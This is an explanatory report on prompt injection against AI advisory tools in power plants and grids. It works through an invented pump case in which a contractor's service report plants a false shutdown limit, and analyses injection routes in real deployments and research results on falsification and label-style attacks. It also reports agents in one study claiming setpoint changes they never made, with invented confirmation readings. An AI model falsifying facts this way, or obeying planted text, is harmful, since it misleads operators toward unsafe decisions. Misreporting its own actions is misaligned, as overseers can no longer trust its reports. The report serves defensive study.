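# Prompt injection against AI advisory tools in critical infrastructure, and what security standards leave uncovered

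## How injected instructions reach an operator

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, which takes text as input and produces text by predicting what follows. The attacker gets text into that input that acts as an instruction the system's owner did not intend. The term dates from 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few.

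Most research on prompt injection concerns chatbots, browser add-ons and coding tools. Language models are now also used in power stations, water works and factories, often as advisory tools. An advisory tool gives a person information or a recommendation but cannot change the process itself, whereas an agent can act through software tools, for example by writing a value to a controller. The advisory tool is safer in one sense, since no text fed to it can open a valve. But the operator, who runs the process from the control room, can open the valve, and may do so partly because of what the tool displays. To affect the process this way, an attacker has to get text into a document, the document's text has to enter the model's input and alter its advice, and the operator has to accept that advice.

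### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from 0, at the machinery, to 4 and 5, in the business offices. A measurement passes through nearly all of these levels as it moves up from the machinery.

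In a power station, for example, a pump that moves cooling water has a temperature sensor on its bearing. The sensor, motor and valves are at level 0. The sensor sends its signal to a controller at level 1, a small industrial computer that repeatedly runs a fixed program and can start or stop the motor. At level 2, a supervisory system gathers values from several controllers and shows them on the operator display, the screen an operator uses to see and control the process (called a human-machine interface in the standards). Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. It stores the bearing temperature every minute, so an engineer can compare tonight's value with last summer's. Email, purchasing, maintenance planning and the document archive are at levels 4 and 5.

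*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, maps AI onto these levels. Predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, and may use data exported from the OT network. The guidance also lists support for operators' decisions as a use of AI at level 3. Some tools run deeper inside the plant than this general pattern suggests. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on a local server because site policy keeps plant data from leaving.

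An advisory tool that answers questions about a pump tends to span the network levels, because it needs the manual and service history from the business side and the readings from the historian. Firewalls between the levels can block connections and suspicious programs, but a service report is an ordinary file that plant staff want to receive, and any instruction inside it is ordinary prose.

### How an advisory tool assembles its input

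The model in an AI advisory tool bases each answer only on its training and the prompt, which is the input that the surrounding software prepares. The prompt usually has three parts.

The tool's developers write the system instructions, which set out the tool's job and its limits. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting injection, includes sample instructions for a factory-monitoring assistant. These instructions restrict the assistant to read-only information from the supervisory system, the production system and the stored readings. They also require every suggested cause of a fault to come with a confidence score and a note that an engineer must verify it. The operator supplies the second part, the question.

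The rest of the prompt is retrieved material, which is often the longest part. The software cuts the plant's documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, it searches the index and copies the best matches into the prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Part of its appeal is that the search can go by meaning as well as by exact words. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory with five years of maintenance logs in which technicians have described the same pump failure in different words; a language model can still find the related entries. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) sketches four stages for such a tool: retrieving records and managing alarms and reports,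 diagnosing faults on request, raising alarms for an analyst to confirm, and writing maintenance reports for repetitive faults. Even at the first stage, the tool is useful only if it reads what other people wrote.

The software then fills in a template with the system instructions, the retrieved passages and the question, in that or a similar order. It converts the result into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The instructions, passages and question all go through the same calculation. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the boundary between instruction and data in such templates as "purely textual", so the model has to infer which parts of the sequence carry authority.

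Developers use special tokens to mark where the system instructions, the user's words and the retrieved material begin and end. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that these markers differ considerably from one model family to the next. Model makers also train their models to give system instructions priority over the user's words, and both priority over retrieved text. The boundary between these parts therefore consists of labels and a trained tendency to respect them, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

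*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this tendency by examining models' internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same every time, the classifiers could detect only the marker's effect. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's words, so style outweighed the markers. In a further 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the output shows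 the effect the attacker sought) rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

However, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of injection through security logs, reports that production-class models now largely withstand direct injection patterns. In one test by Ye and colleagues, most models resisted a standard injection almost every time. The reason for this resistance is disputed. If a model resists because its internal state reflects that the passage came from a document, it should resist new attacks as well. But it might instead be responding to wording that resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues argue for this second explanation, and point out that human testers still get through models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an instruction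 written for a particular plant.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Software engineers have dealt with data being mistaken for commands before, in SQL injection. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. Suppose a plant has a web page where staff look up service reports by pump number. If a careless programmer puts the typed number directly into the text of an SQL command, a visitor can type certain punctuation to end the data field early and then add more SQL. The database engine runs the addition as part of the command, which can expose or alter the entire database.

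Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the pump number belongs, and the database engine works out the command's structure from that alone. The program sends the pump number separately as a value, so the engine never interprets any of its characters as SQL.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against applying the remedy for SQL injection to prompt injection in his post of 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that many colleagues with a background in web security assumed the two problems were alike. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so an engineer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over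 text in the data that resembles them, or mark which passages are data, but in his account these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) draws a less firm line, treating prompt injection as a modern form of classical injection. It cites an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, that describes prompt injection as improper neutralisation of input. The developer does make the same mistake in both cases, joining trusted and untrusted text and then relying on the result. Untrusted text here means text that someone other than the tool's owner or authorised user could have written or altered. But the analogy fails on neutralisation. SQL has a short list of characters with special meaning, which a program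 can disarm. A program can also strip counterfeit role markers from a document, but it cannot strip every sentence that might work as an instruction, since any English sentence might. David C makes a similar point about filters that block known phrases, which an attacker can always rephrase.

He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a privileged component that an attacker without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the designer should limit what it can do and look for another technology if the remaining risk is too great. This advice suits agents, because their actions can be restricted. An advisory tool takes no actions, but its answers still appear on the operator's screen, and an attacker who controls them can exploit whatever trust the operator has in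 the tool.

### The pump example

The following case shows the whole path. The plant, the people and every number in it are invented.

A power station has two cooling-water pumps. Pump A is running, and pump B is in pieces in the workshop. Pump A's manual says that its bearing normally runs at about 70 °C, that the alarm limit is 90 °C, and that the operator must stop the pump at 95 °C. The controller raises the alarm automatically but does not stop the pump. Some plants would add a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, but this bearing does not have one.

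In March a contractor overhauls pump A and emails a four-page service report. Nearly all of it is accurate, but the last page includes an instruction between remarks on grease and shaft alignment. It is addressed to any AI system that processes the report, and says to treat 110 °C as the shutdown limit for this bearing and omit the older figure from answers. The author could have hidden the instruction in white type on a white page, but that may not be necessary because few people read the report to the end. A maintenance planner checks the work against the invoice and files the report in the document archive, at level 4. Overnight the tool's software adds it to the index.

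Nothing happens for four months. Then, at 02:00 on a July night, the bearing reaches 90 °C and an alarm appears on the operator display. By 02:30 the reading is 96 °C and rising about one degree every five minutes. Pump B cannot take over, so if the operator stops pump A, the station has to cut its output. The operator asks the advisory tool how long pump A can keep running.

The software adds three things to the prompt: the current reading and trend from the historian, the manual's page on bearing temperatures, and the March service report, which ranks high in the search because it is the latest document about this pump. Within seconds, the software answers that the bearing is at 96 °C, 14 degrees below a shutdown limit of 110 °C, and will reach that limit in about 70 minutes at the present rate. It recommends keeping the pump running, checking the temperature every ten minutes, and doing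 an inspection at the next planned outage. Below the answer is a link to the service report.

The correct advice was to stop the pump, because the bearing had passed its real limit five minutes earlier. But the operator sees a fluent answer with the right temperature and trend, sound arithmetic and a genuine document behind it. It recommends keeping the pump running, which the shift would prefer anyway. An operator who remembers the 95 °C limit or opens the manual defeats the attack. Otherwise, the pump keeps running and the bearing may seize.

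Whoever wrote the sentence never touched the OT network. The sensor, the controller and the historian all worked correctly, and the tool did nothing that its owner had forbidden. This is a falsification, an injection meant to make the model report a false fact, here a wrong limit. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested falsification and injections with four other aims on industrial documents. One task had models turn sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. Falsification succeeded more often than the others in every task. The researchers suggest this is because it looks like a routine correction to a figure in a document, rather than an open demand that the model break its rules.

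### Neighbouring problems

The sentence in the service report is an indirect prompt injection because it reaches the model through material the model reads, not through the user's request. In a direct injection, the user writes the hostile text. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of indirect injection to Greshake and colleagues (2023). The victims of indirect injection come across a third party's content during normal work, as the operator did in July. For a plant that trusts its operators, indirect injection is a much greater risk than direct injection.

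The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks in part by what the attacker must control. A direct attack requires access to the model's question box, an indirect attack requires control of a resource the model reads, and data poisoning requires control over training. NIST treats jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the restrictions a model's makers have placed on its output, as one kind of direct attack. The pump injection involves no forbidden output. A bearing limit is harmless to write about, so a filter that looks for dangerous content would find none.

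Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, and NIST judges it hard to carry out because attackers seldom control the training process. The two attacks also need different repairs. If the owner deletes the March report from the archive and the index, it will not affect the next answer about pump A, but a model trained on poisoned examples keeps the fault until someone retrains or replaces it.

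A model can hallucinate without an attacker. It may give a limit of 110 °C simply because that figure is plausible for a bearing, even though nothing in its input accounts for it. The operator sees much the same screen as after a prompt injection, and an investigator would need a record of the full prompt to tell which occurred. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and misinformation as separate entries.

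Injection is hardest to distinguish from plain false data. Suppose the contractor's report contained no sentence addressed to an AI system, only a table giving the bearing's shutdown limit as 110 °C. This would be a forgery or a typing error, and it could mislead a human reader just as well. The model would then have two conflicting figures in its input, one from the manual and one from the report, and a good tool might display both. The injected sentence settles the conflict by directing the model to use one figure and drop the other. In practice, the two categories overlap. A line stating that the new limit replaces the one in the manual is normal in an engineering document, and whether it counts as an instruction or a fact depends mostly on who wrote it and with what authority.

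Plant documents make prompt injection harder to defend against because many of them consist of instructions. For example, a manual might contain an instruction to stop the pump at 95 °C, which the tool is supposed to pass on to the operator. Schmotz and colleagues studied similar documents, the instruction files that users install to extend an agent's abilities. They found that defences which separate instructions from data are poorly suited to files made up entirely of instructions. A defence for these files has to judge whether an instruction is harmful, which requires knowledge of the context.

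Attackers also use AI themselves, which is a separate problem from prompt injection. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to the report, Claude identified a gateway to the OT side from inside the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, and tried passwords against it without success.

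### Who can write into the input

A plant owner can use this to list the people whose words can end up in the prompt. The right-hand column below does so for the pump.

| Part of the input | Who can write into it | How it could mislead about pump A |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The tool's vendor; the owner's engineers who configure it | A wrong limit in the set-up, through error or sabotage |
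| Operator's question | The operator; the author of anything the operator pastes in | Text copied from a contractor's email |
| Manuals, data sheets, offers | Suppliers; anyone who can alter the file on its way | A "revised" page of the pump manual |
| Service and inspection reports | Contractors and their subcontractors | The March report |
| Shift notes, work orders, change notes | Staff; anyone using a staff login | A note claiming that engineering approved a higher limit |
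| Emails and tickets | Anyone outside the plant who can send one | A message that staff file with the pump's history |
| Logs, alarm comments, sensor labels | Devices; people whose input a device records; an intruder | A comment attached to the bearing alarm |

Contractors and suppliers matter most in the pump example because the plant asks for their documents and has good reason to trust them. Even if the contractor's firm is honest, one employee could add the sentence, or an intruder on the firm's computers could put it into the template used for every report, where it would reach all of the firm's customers. Watson and colleagues treat hostile text in source documents as one of the two most feasible routes into industrial tools. The other route is through automated instructions on their way to the model, and they imitated it by adding text at the end of the prompt.

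Staff notes are easy to overlook as a source of injections because insiders write them. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that help run computer networks, places its injections in everyday material like this, including tickets, monitoring alerts, runbook excerpts, change notes and chat messages. It surrounds them with real diagnostic detail, because a document containing only a hostile instruction would be unrealistic. It also records which claim of authority each injection uses to make an unsafe step look approved. A shift note that cites the engineering department would work the same way when an operator asks about pump A.

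Injected instructions can sit in the text that accompanies a historian's numeric readings, including sensor labels, alarm comments, and log messages that repeat what somebody typed, such as the name given in a failed login. An outsider can sometimes write into a log without breaking into anything, and an intruder who has broken in can write whatever the log format allows. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models acting as repair agents on 42 constructed cloud log entries, 32 of them attacks. When the models had permission to carry out fixes, one never ran the planted command word for word, while another did so in 86.2% of the attack trials.

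The blog post *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) showed how text in a model's context could lead an agent to act on plant equipment. It recommended that such systems be read-only by default, that a person confirm every action, and that developers treat emails, PDFs and logs as hostile. The tool in the pump example meets the first two conditions, since it can only read and a person makes the decision, but that person is deciding at 2:30 a.m. with the wrong limit on the screen.

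## An AI assistant at two gas power plants

GE Vernova makes gas turbines and the controllers that run them. Fu and Gabriel, two of its researchers, report on an advisory tool that helps staff at two gas power plants investigate shutdowns and alarms. They describe the language model's inputs and the ordinary software around it in enough detail for readers to work out where an injected instruction could get in.

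### What operators ask it

A gas turbine's controller runs its control logic every few tens of milliseconds. The logic consists of function blocks, each of which does one job, such as comparing two numbers or running a timer. Signals carry the output of one block to the inputs of others. When a protective signal turns true, the controller shuts down, or "trips", the turbine. A senior engineer then has to look for the cause by following the signal backwards through the block diagrams, which can take hours. General knowledge of turbines is not enough, because no two plants have identical logic.

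The assistant traces signals for the user. In one example, a user asks what produces L86CBPS_F_A, a protective signal that turns true when a compressor bleed valve is not where the controller told it to be. The assistant follows the signal back through three blocks to an equation with four inputs. It explains that for the signal to be true, L14HT must be true, L14HS must be false, and either the valve's position error or a latch that keeps the signal on must be true.

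A trace of this kind shows what could have caused a trip, but someone has to check the readings from that moment to find the actual cause. Fu and Gabriel report only one field case, a replay of a trip from October 2025 in which the trace pointed to the valve's position error. A separate part of the system then checked the historian and found that the valve had not moved: the controller's command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve's reported position stayed near 97.

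Site policies on plant data rule out a model in the cloud, so the database, application and model share a single on-site server. The researchers used a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 for their measurements, a much smaller model than the leading commercial ones. The same policies stop the tool from sending usage data to GE Vernova, so Fu and Gabriel have no figures on whether operators respond faster with it or whether the plants run more of the time.

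### How the design changed

The assistant needs a map of the control logic, and the team first tried to build one from a 6,979-page PDF, the printout that engineers routinely exchange. They gave each page as an image to a vision-language model and asked it to list the blocks, signals, connections and equations. Results on individual pages looked plausible. Over the whole document, however, only 51% of the connections reported by the larger Qwen model they used exist in the plant's logic. The model copied 36% of equations exactly, down from 75% on a sample of 100 pages. The run took 3.1 hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $124. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on the sample, where 24% of the connections it reported and 4% of its equations were correct. The researchers could not measure how many real connections the models missed.

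Much of the trouble came from the document. About 65% of its pages were not diagrams, but the model still identified blocks and signals on them. Printed labels often differed from the names the controller uses, and connections between pages were lost. The team then asked controls engineers where the printout came from and learned that ToolboxST, the program engineers use to write the logic, can export the same information as a table. This table, the Block Pin Report, has one row for every input or output of every block. For one turbine controller it had 168,220 rows, which software turned into a graph of 58,644 nodes in under ten seconds on a laptop. The graph for a whole plant with seven controllers has 221,406 nodes and 402,240 links and takes under 30 seconds to build.

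Even with a correct graph, the team had to decide how to search it. In their second prototype, the model worked as an agent. It chose a search tool, read the result, and then either searched again or answered. It made as many as 31 searches for a single question and sometimes answered without making any. Operators' questions about control logic require only eight operations, such as looking up a block or tracing a signal upstream, so there was no need for a model to devise a new search plan each time.

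In the deployed version, software first tries to recognise the question from set phrases such as "what drives". If that fails, the model picks one of the eight operations or marks the question as unsupported, in which case the assistant declines to answer. Software then looks up the names in the question. If a name fits several blocks, the assistant asks which one the user means; one block name occurs in more than 150 places in a single controller. A fixed query then retrieves the relevant part of the graph, up to ten steps away and 150 nodes in total, and records whether anything was cut off. Finally, the model explains this evidence in prose. The user also sees the retrieved graph, which the model cannot alter.

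Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, each asked three times, with the same graph and the same Qwen model.

| Measure | Model plans the search | Fixed software searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Response time at the 95th percentile | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Mean tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean database requests per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
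| Overlap of retrieved nodes between repeated runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The speed and repeatability figures are solid for this workload, but the 94% score is weaker evidence. The questions were generated from templates around a single alarm, software generated the reference answers, and another language model graded the responses. Fu and Gabriel treat the score as a way to compare the two designs and say it does not establish accuracy in the field.

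Fu and Gabriel's own example suggests that the model can retrieve the right information and still describe it incorrectly. The model described L14HS as a high-speed condition and L14HT as a high-temperature one. In the standard numbering of power-system devices, however, 14 stands for an underspeed device, so L14HT is probably a speed signal too, and the model's descriptions seem to be guesses based on the letters. Fu and Gabriel do not comment on this.

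### Where an injected instruction could enter

Fu and Gabriel do not discuss prompt injection. Their safeguards deal with unintentional failures such as ambiguous names, unsupported questions and outdated logic. The rest of this part is therefore an analysis of their published design, not a report of their findings.

Most of what the assistant reads is a fixed engineering record. Block types, connections and equations have a strict form, so an English sentence in place of an equation would stand out. The people who can change this record are the plant's controls engineers, the supplier's engineers, contractors who work on the controllers, and any intruder who takes over one of their computers. They can also alter the control logic itself, which is a worse problem than a misleading assistant. It may be easier to tamper with the exported table on its way to the assistant's server, and Fu and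 Gabriel describe no check for this. The software would then build a consistent but wrong graph, though the cause would be false data rather than prompt injection.

The export can also include free-text descriptions of blocks and their inputs and outputs. The same people can edit these descriptions, which have no effect on how the turbine runs, so a reviewer checking a change to the logic has more reason to study the equations than to read every description. Fu and Gabriel store the descriptions in the graph. They say the evidence given to the model includes equations, signal mappings and chains of dependencies, but do not specify whether it also includes the descriptions.

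An owner can check whether the descriptions reach the model by reading one full prompt. Leaving them out makes injection harder, because an attacker has little more than signal names and equations to work with. But the model also loses the information that shows whether L14HT concerns speed or temperature, so it is more likely to guess wrong.

If a hostile description reaches the model, the search is already over, so the injected text can change the explanation but not which blocks the software retrieves. For instance, it could make the model leave out one of the conditions for a trip. The graph beside the explanation would still show the correct equation. An engineer who reads it would catch the error, but an operator who asked the assistant because the equations are hard to read might not.

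The prototype that let the model run its own searches was more exposed to prompt injection. The model read each result before choosing the next search, and one of its tools accepted any query written in the database's query language. A malicious description in an early result could therefore have redirected the later searches. The PDF prototype would have taken in any malicious text in nearly 7,000 pages. The team dropped both prototypes for reasons of accuracy, speed and cost, and doing so also removed these routes for injection.

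The control-logic assistant is one layer of a larger system for operators, which also has read-only connections to the plant's alarm server and historian. Alarm messages are partly free text, but in the one case that Fu and Gabriel describe, the system used numerical readings. The contractor's service report that misled the operator in the pump example could not enter the control-logic graph, though it could enter a neighbouring tool that searches maintenance records. GE Vernova is moving towards tools that read more text. For electricity grids, it lists alarm analysis, log analysis and a virtual operator assistant among the features it is working on.

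### What an air gap leaves open

Fu and Gabriel call the two plants air-gapped, meaning that their networks have no connection to the internet or to other outside networks. The site policies they describe stop the plants' logic and readings from reaching a cloud provider, and the air gap makes it much harder for an intruder to send commands to a machine inside. Neither the policies nor the air gap does much to control the content of files that staff bring in on purpose.

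A plant has to bring in files, including a new export for the assistant whenever the control logic changes and updates to the assistant's model and software. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives firmware updates for devices in isolated networks as an example of why plants still use USB drives. It advises owners to authorise each drive, scan it for malware before and after use, and compare hashes when files travel between an integrator and the plant. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

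These measures would stop someone from swapping or editing a file in transit, but they do not help if the hostile sentence was in the file from the start. The malware scan will find no code in that sentence, and the hash will match because the file is exactly what the contractor sent. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, lists engineering firms, system integrators and vendors among the increasingly frequent targets of attacks on OT in 2025. These firms write many of the documents that a plant carries across its air gap.

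Engineering files can also carry conventional attacks. CISA's *GE Gas Power ToolBoxST* describes a flaw in older versions of ToolBoxST, the program that produces the Block Pin Report. A crafted project file could make the program leak data from the computer that opened it. GE removed the flaw by disabling a feature of the file format that the program did not need, and GE Gas Power's *Vulnerabilities in ToolBoxST* (2022) reports no known malicious use. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, for the same reason that the fix for SQL injection does not work against it.

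Isolation makes the attack harder in one respect, because an outside attacker cannot see the assistant's answers and so cannot use them to adjust a failed injection and try again. But plants that keep their data on site tend to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker who knows or guesses which model a plant uses can test wording on a private copy before sending the plant any documents.

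### Other tools for plant and grid operators

Some operators' tools depend on outside text far more than GE Vernova's does. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the high-voltage grid for most of California and part of Nevada. In 2025 it began a pilot of OATI Genie, an assistant that helps staff check requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. *Inside CAISO's Journey to Efficiency and Reliability with AI* (Gopinathan, Thakur and Rahimi, 2025) describes how it works. Companies that own or operate grid equipment submit an outage card, a form with fields for the equipment and the type of work, plus written notes. A language model compares the notes with the rest of the card and flags anything missing or inconsistent. Another part of the tool finds similar past outages and has the model compare the new card with them. Every night, a scheduled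 job combines the next day's outages with operating procedures and public market data in a report for the operators. The plan was to give users a test version in December 2025.

People outside CAISO write these notes, so they are untrusted text. An instruction in a note could make the model report that everything matches. The operator would then see no warning, and a missing warning is harder to notice than a wrong number. The comparison with past outages could also bring an old note back into the prompt long after the work it describes was finished. The slides do not address this risk. CAISO's main protection is its existing review procedure. Outages are submitted up to 120 days ahead, and engineers review each one several times between submission and the day itself. This protection weakens if the engineers come to rely on the tool's flags.

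Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, promise that the tool's suggestions "will remain advisory" and that operators keep the final decision. They also present retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, because it ties answers to source material that staff can verify. It probably does help, but an attacker may be able to write in any of the retrieved sources, so retrieval can also bring planted false information into the answers. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developers test each component separately before combining them. Such tests would catch an injection only if the test material included one.

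The tool at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, has a narrower use. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes it as a system that helps workers navigate the plant's technical documents and runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors on site. It only searches and reports, but executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon, the start-up that makes the tool, told Utility Dive that it could eventually play a more direct role in operations. If that happens, an old document that today would only mislead a search could affect how the plant runs.

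Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents that already change plant settings. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, produces very dry air of the kind some factories need, and several research groups use it daily. The agents could change setpoints, the target values for the plant's controllers, but only through fixed software that checked each command against limits. They brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of 14 live runs. Even without an attack, the software rejected 25 of the agents' 61 commands, mostly because an agent had tried to change a setpoint that was off limits for that run.

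In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents also reported setpoint changes that they had never made. For more than three hours, one agent issued no commands but reported five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant.

Joo and Kim did not study injection, but their results on memory are relevant to it. The plant's staff keep a journal of incidents and repairs. When the agents could search the journal, they called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. When the researchers copied a lesson from the journal into the prompt, the agents used it. A hostile sentence in the journal would therefore rarely reach the model through search, but once someone had copied it into the prompt as a lesson, the model would read it with every task. For two of the incidents, the researchers had another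 language model write the lesson from the journal entry. If a plant did this routinely, that model would read the hostile sentence first, and its summary could carry the false claim into the prompt without the wording that might have revealed the attack.

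## Tests of hidden instructions in industrial documents

Fu and Gabriel measured how often their assistant answered correctly, but they report no test with a hostile document. The most direct evidence about such documents comes from a Purdue University experiment in which Watson and colleagues added injections to the input of industrial document tasks. In a paper published in November 2026, they report that 65.1% of 3,000 attack trials succeeded. The success rate varied so much between models and between kinds of attack that the average is of little use to a plant owner.

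### The Purdue experiment

In each trial, a language model had to turn industrial information into a structured record. The six tasks included the maintenance work order and a procurement record filled in from a supplier's offer. The researchers are more broadly concerned about compliance paperwork, such as safety data sheets, quality-control documents and digital product passports, which are electronic records of what a product contains and where it came from.

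The injections had five aims, including falsification, overrides that tell the model to drop its instructions, and exfiltration, which tries to make the model copy confidential information into its output. In half of the trials, the injection was inside the source document, like the sentence in the contractor's March report. In the other half, the researchers appended it to the end of the prompt. They tested five models and counted an injection as successful if the output contained marker text tied to it. They also did 150 runs without an injection.

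Injections inside the source document succeeded in 57.0% of trials, and those appended outside it succeeded in 73.2%. Watson and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that a model may give more weight to text near where it starts writing its answer. But because the appended text was no longer inside a document, the model may also have treated it as part of the user's request. A test that put the whole source document last in the prompt could separate these explanations. The answer matters for retrieval tools because developers can choose where in the prompt to put the retrieved passages.

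The researchers conclude that, besides cleaning source documents, defenders should give priority to stopping instructions added to a prompt in transit. This advice is doubtful for a power station, because anyone who can change prompts on their way to the model is already inside the tool's software and could probably change the answers too. An attacker can write a sentence in a service report without that access, so the lower figure of 57.0% is for the more likely attack.

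The choice of model mattered far more than the route. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet succeeded in 10.7% of trials, against 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. If every model faced the same number of attacks, the remaining three averaged about 75%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which five models the researchers picked. They suggest that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could be worth their higher cost because they resist attacks better, but plants whose policies rule out cloud models don't have that option.

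Falsification was the most successful aim in every task and worked in 97% of trials on the maintenance task. Even on Claude Sonnet, it worked in 45% of trials, compared with an average of 10.7% across all five aims. If each aim had the same number of trials, the other four succeeded only about 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet, and falsification accounted for more than four-fifths of the successful attacks on it.

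Attacks on Claude Sonnet probably succeeded much more than 45% of the time on maintenance records. If the 3,000 trials were spread evenly, 100 of them tested falsification on the maintenance task, with 20 on each model. If 97 of those 100 succeeded, at least 17 of the 20 on Claude Sonnet did (85%). This is an inference from the totals, and it holds only if the 97% covers all five models equally. A rate that high would make some sense, because a good work order should take account of technicians' notes, and those notes often correct or explain away a sensor reading, so a false correction looks like many genuine ones.

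Some of Claude Sonnet's outputs also included a warning about the attack. In one procurement trial, the document contained an instruction to change the quoted price to one cent. The model entered the real total of $11,040 and added a compliance flag describing the suspected injection. In another trial, it flagged a suspicious passage in a supplier's offer, but the flag repeated the confidential reference number that the attacker wanted. A place for such warnings would be valuable in an advisory tool. The operator of pump A would have been much better off if the screen had warned that the service report contained an instruction to change the shutdown limit.

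### Why a false fact is hard to reject

An open command to ignore earlier instructions is fairly easy to recognise because it conflicts with the system instructions, does not belong in a service report, and tends to use familiar wording. Model makers can collect thousands of examples and train against them. The May 2026 study *Poisoning the Watchtower* found resistance to simple injections in security logs, but false claims of authority and forged log structure often still worked on GPT-4o mini, especially when the model wrote summaries.

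A false fact can mislead a model without making it abandon its task. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the data in an agent's input into a trusted part, which the software generates, and an untrusted part. In an email, for example, the sender field is trusted and the body is not. They use "agent data injection" for attacks in which the model mistakes untrusted text for trusted data, rather than for an instruction. The model then does what the user asked, but with the attacker's values.

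Most defences try to stop a model from treating data as instructions, so they can miss a false value that the model reads as data. Choi and colleagues tested web-browsing and coding agents with state-of-the-art defences. Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, but data injections, which disguised text as metadata, succeeded in up to 50.0%. This is a narrower kind of attack than writing a wrong limit into a report. The equivalent at the plant would be a passage in the March report that the model mistook for the archive's own record of engineering approval.

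Removing the command does not always help the attacker. In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Zhu (2026) planted text that resembles a label, such as a note on a document's source or on whether readers may quote it. The models were told not to reveal secret strings in the documents, and Zhu counted how often they did. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked the strings in an average of 30.0% of trials with explicit commands and 20.5% with labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro also leaked more often with commands. GPT-5.5 rarely leaked, but its rate was slightly higher with labels (0.1% with commands, 1.2% with labels). Qwen3.5-397B leaked at nearly the same rate with commands (85.1%) and labels (87.5%).

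Zhu's single-author preprint is about leaked secrets, so it is only indirect evidence about false facts. But it suggests that an attack on a weakly protected model works almost as well without the command, which contains the wording a filter would look for. The Qwen result is also relevant to the gas plants in the previous section because GE Vernova's assistant uses a smaller model from the same Qwen 3.5 family.

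A model needs independent knowledge to reject a false fact. A price of one cent is absurd for an order of $11,040, and the real total was in the same document. But a shutdown limit of 110 °C is believable for a bearing, and the model's training probably did not include the right limit for this particular pump. The only evidence against the false figure is then the manual, and if the software did not retrieve the page that gives the limit, the model has nothing to compare the figure with.

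Training a model to distrust all corrections would not solve this either. Engineers revise limits, suppliers issue new data sheets, and technicians find sensors that have been reading too high. An advisory tool that ignored such updates would give wrong answers even when no one was attacking it.

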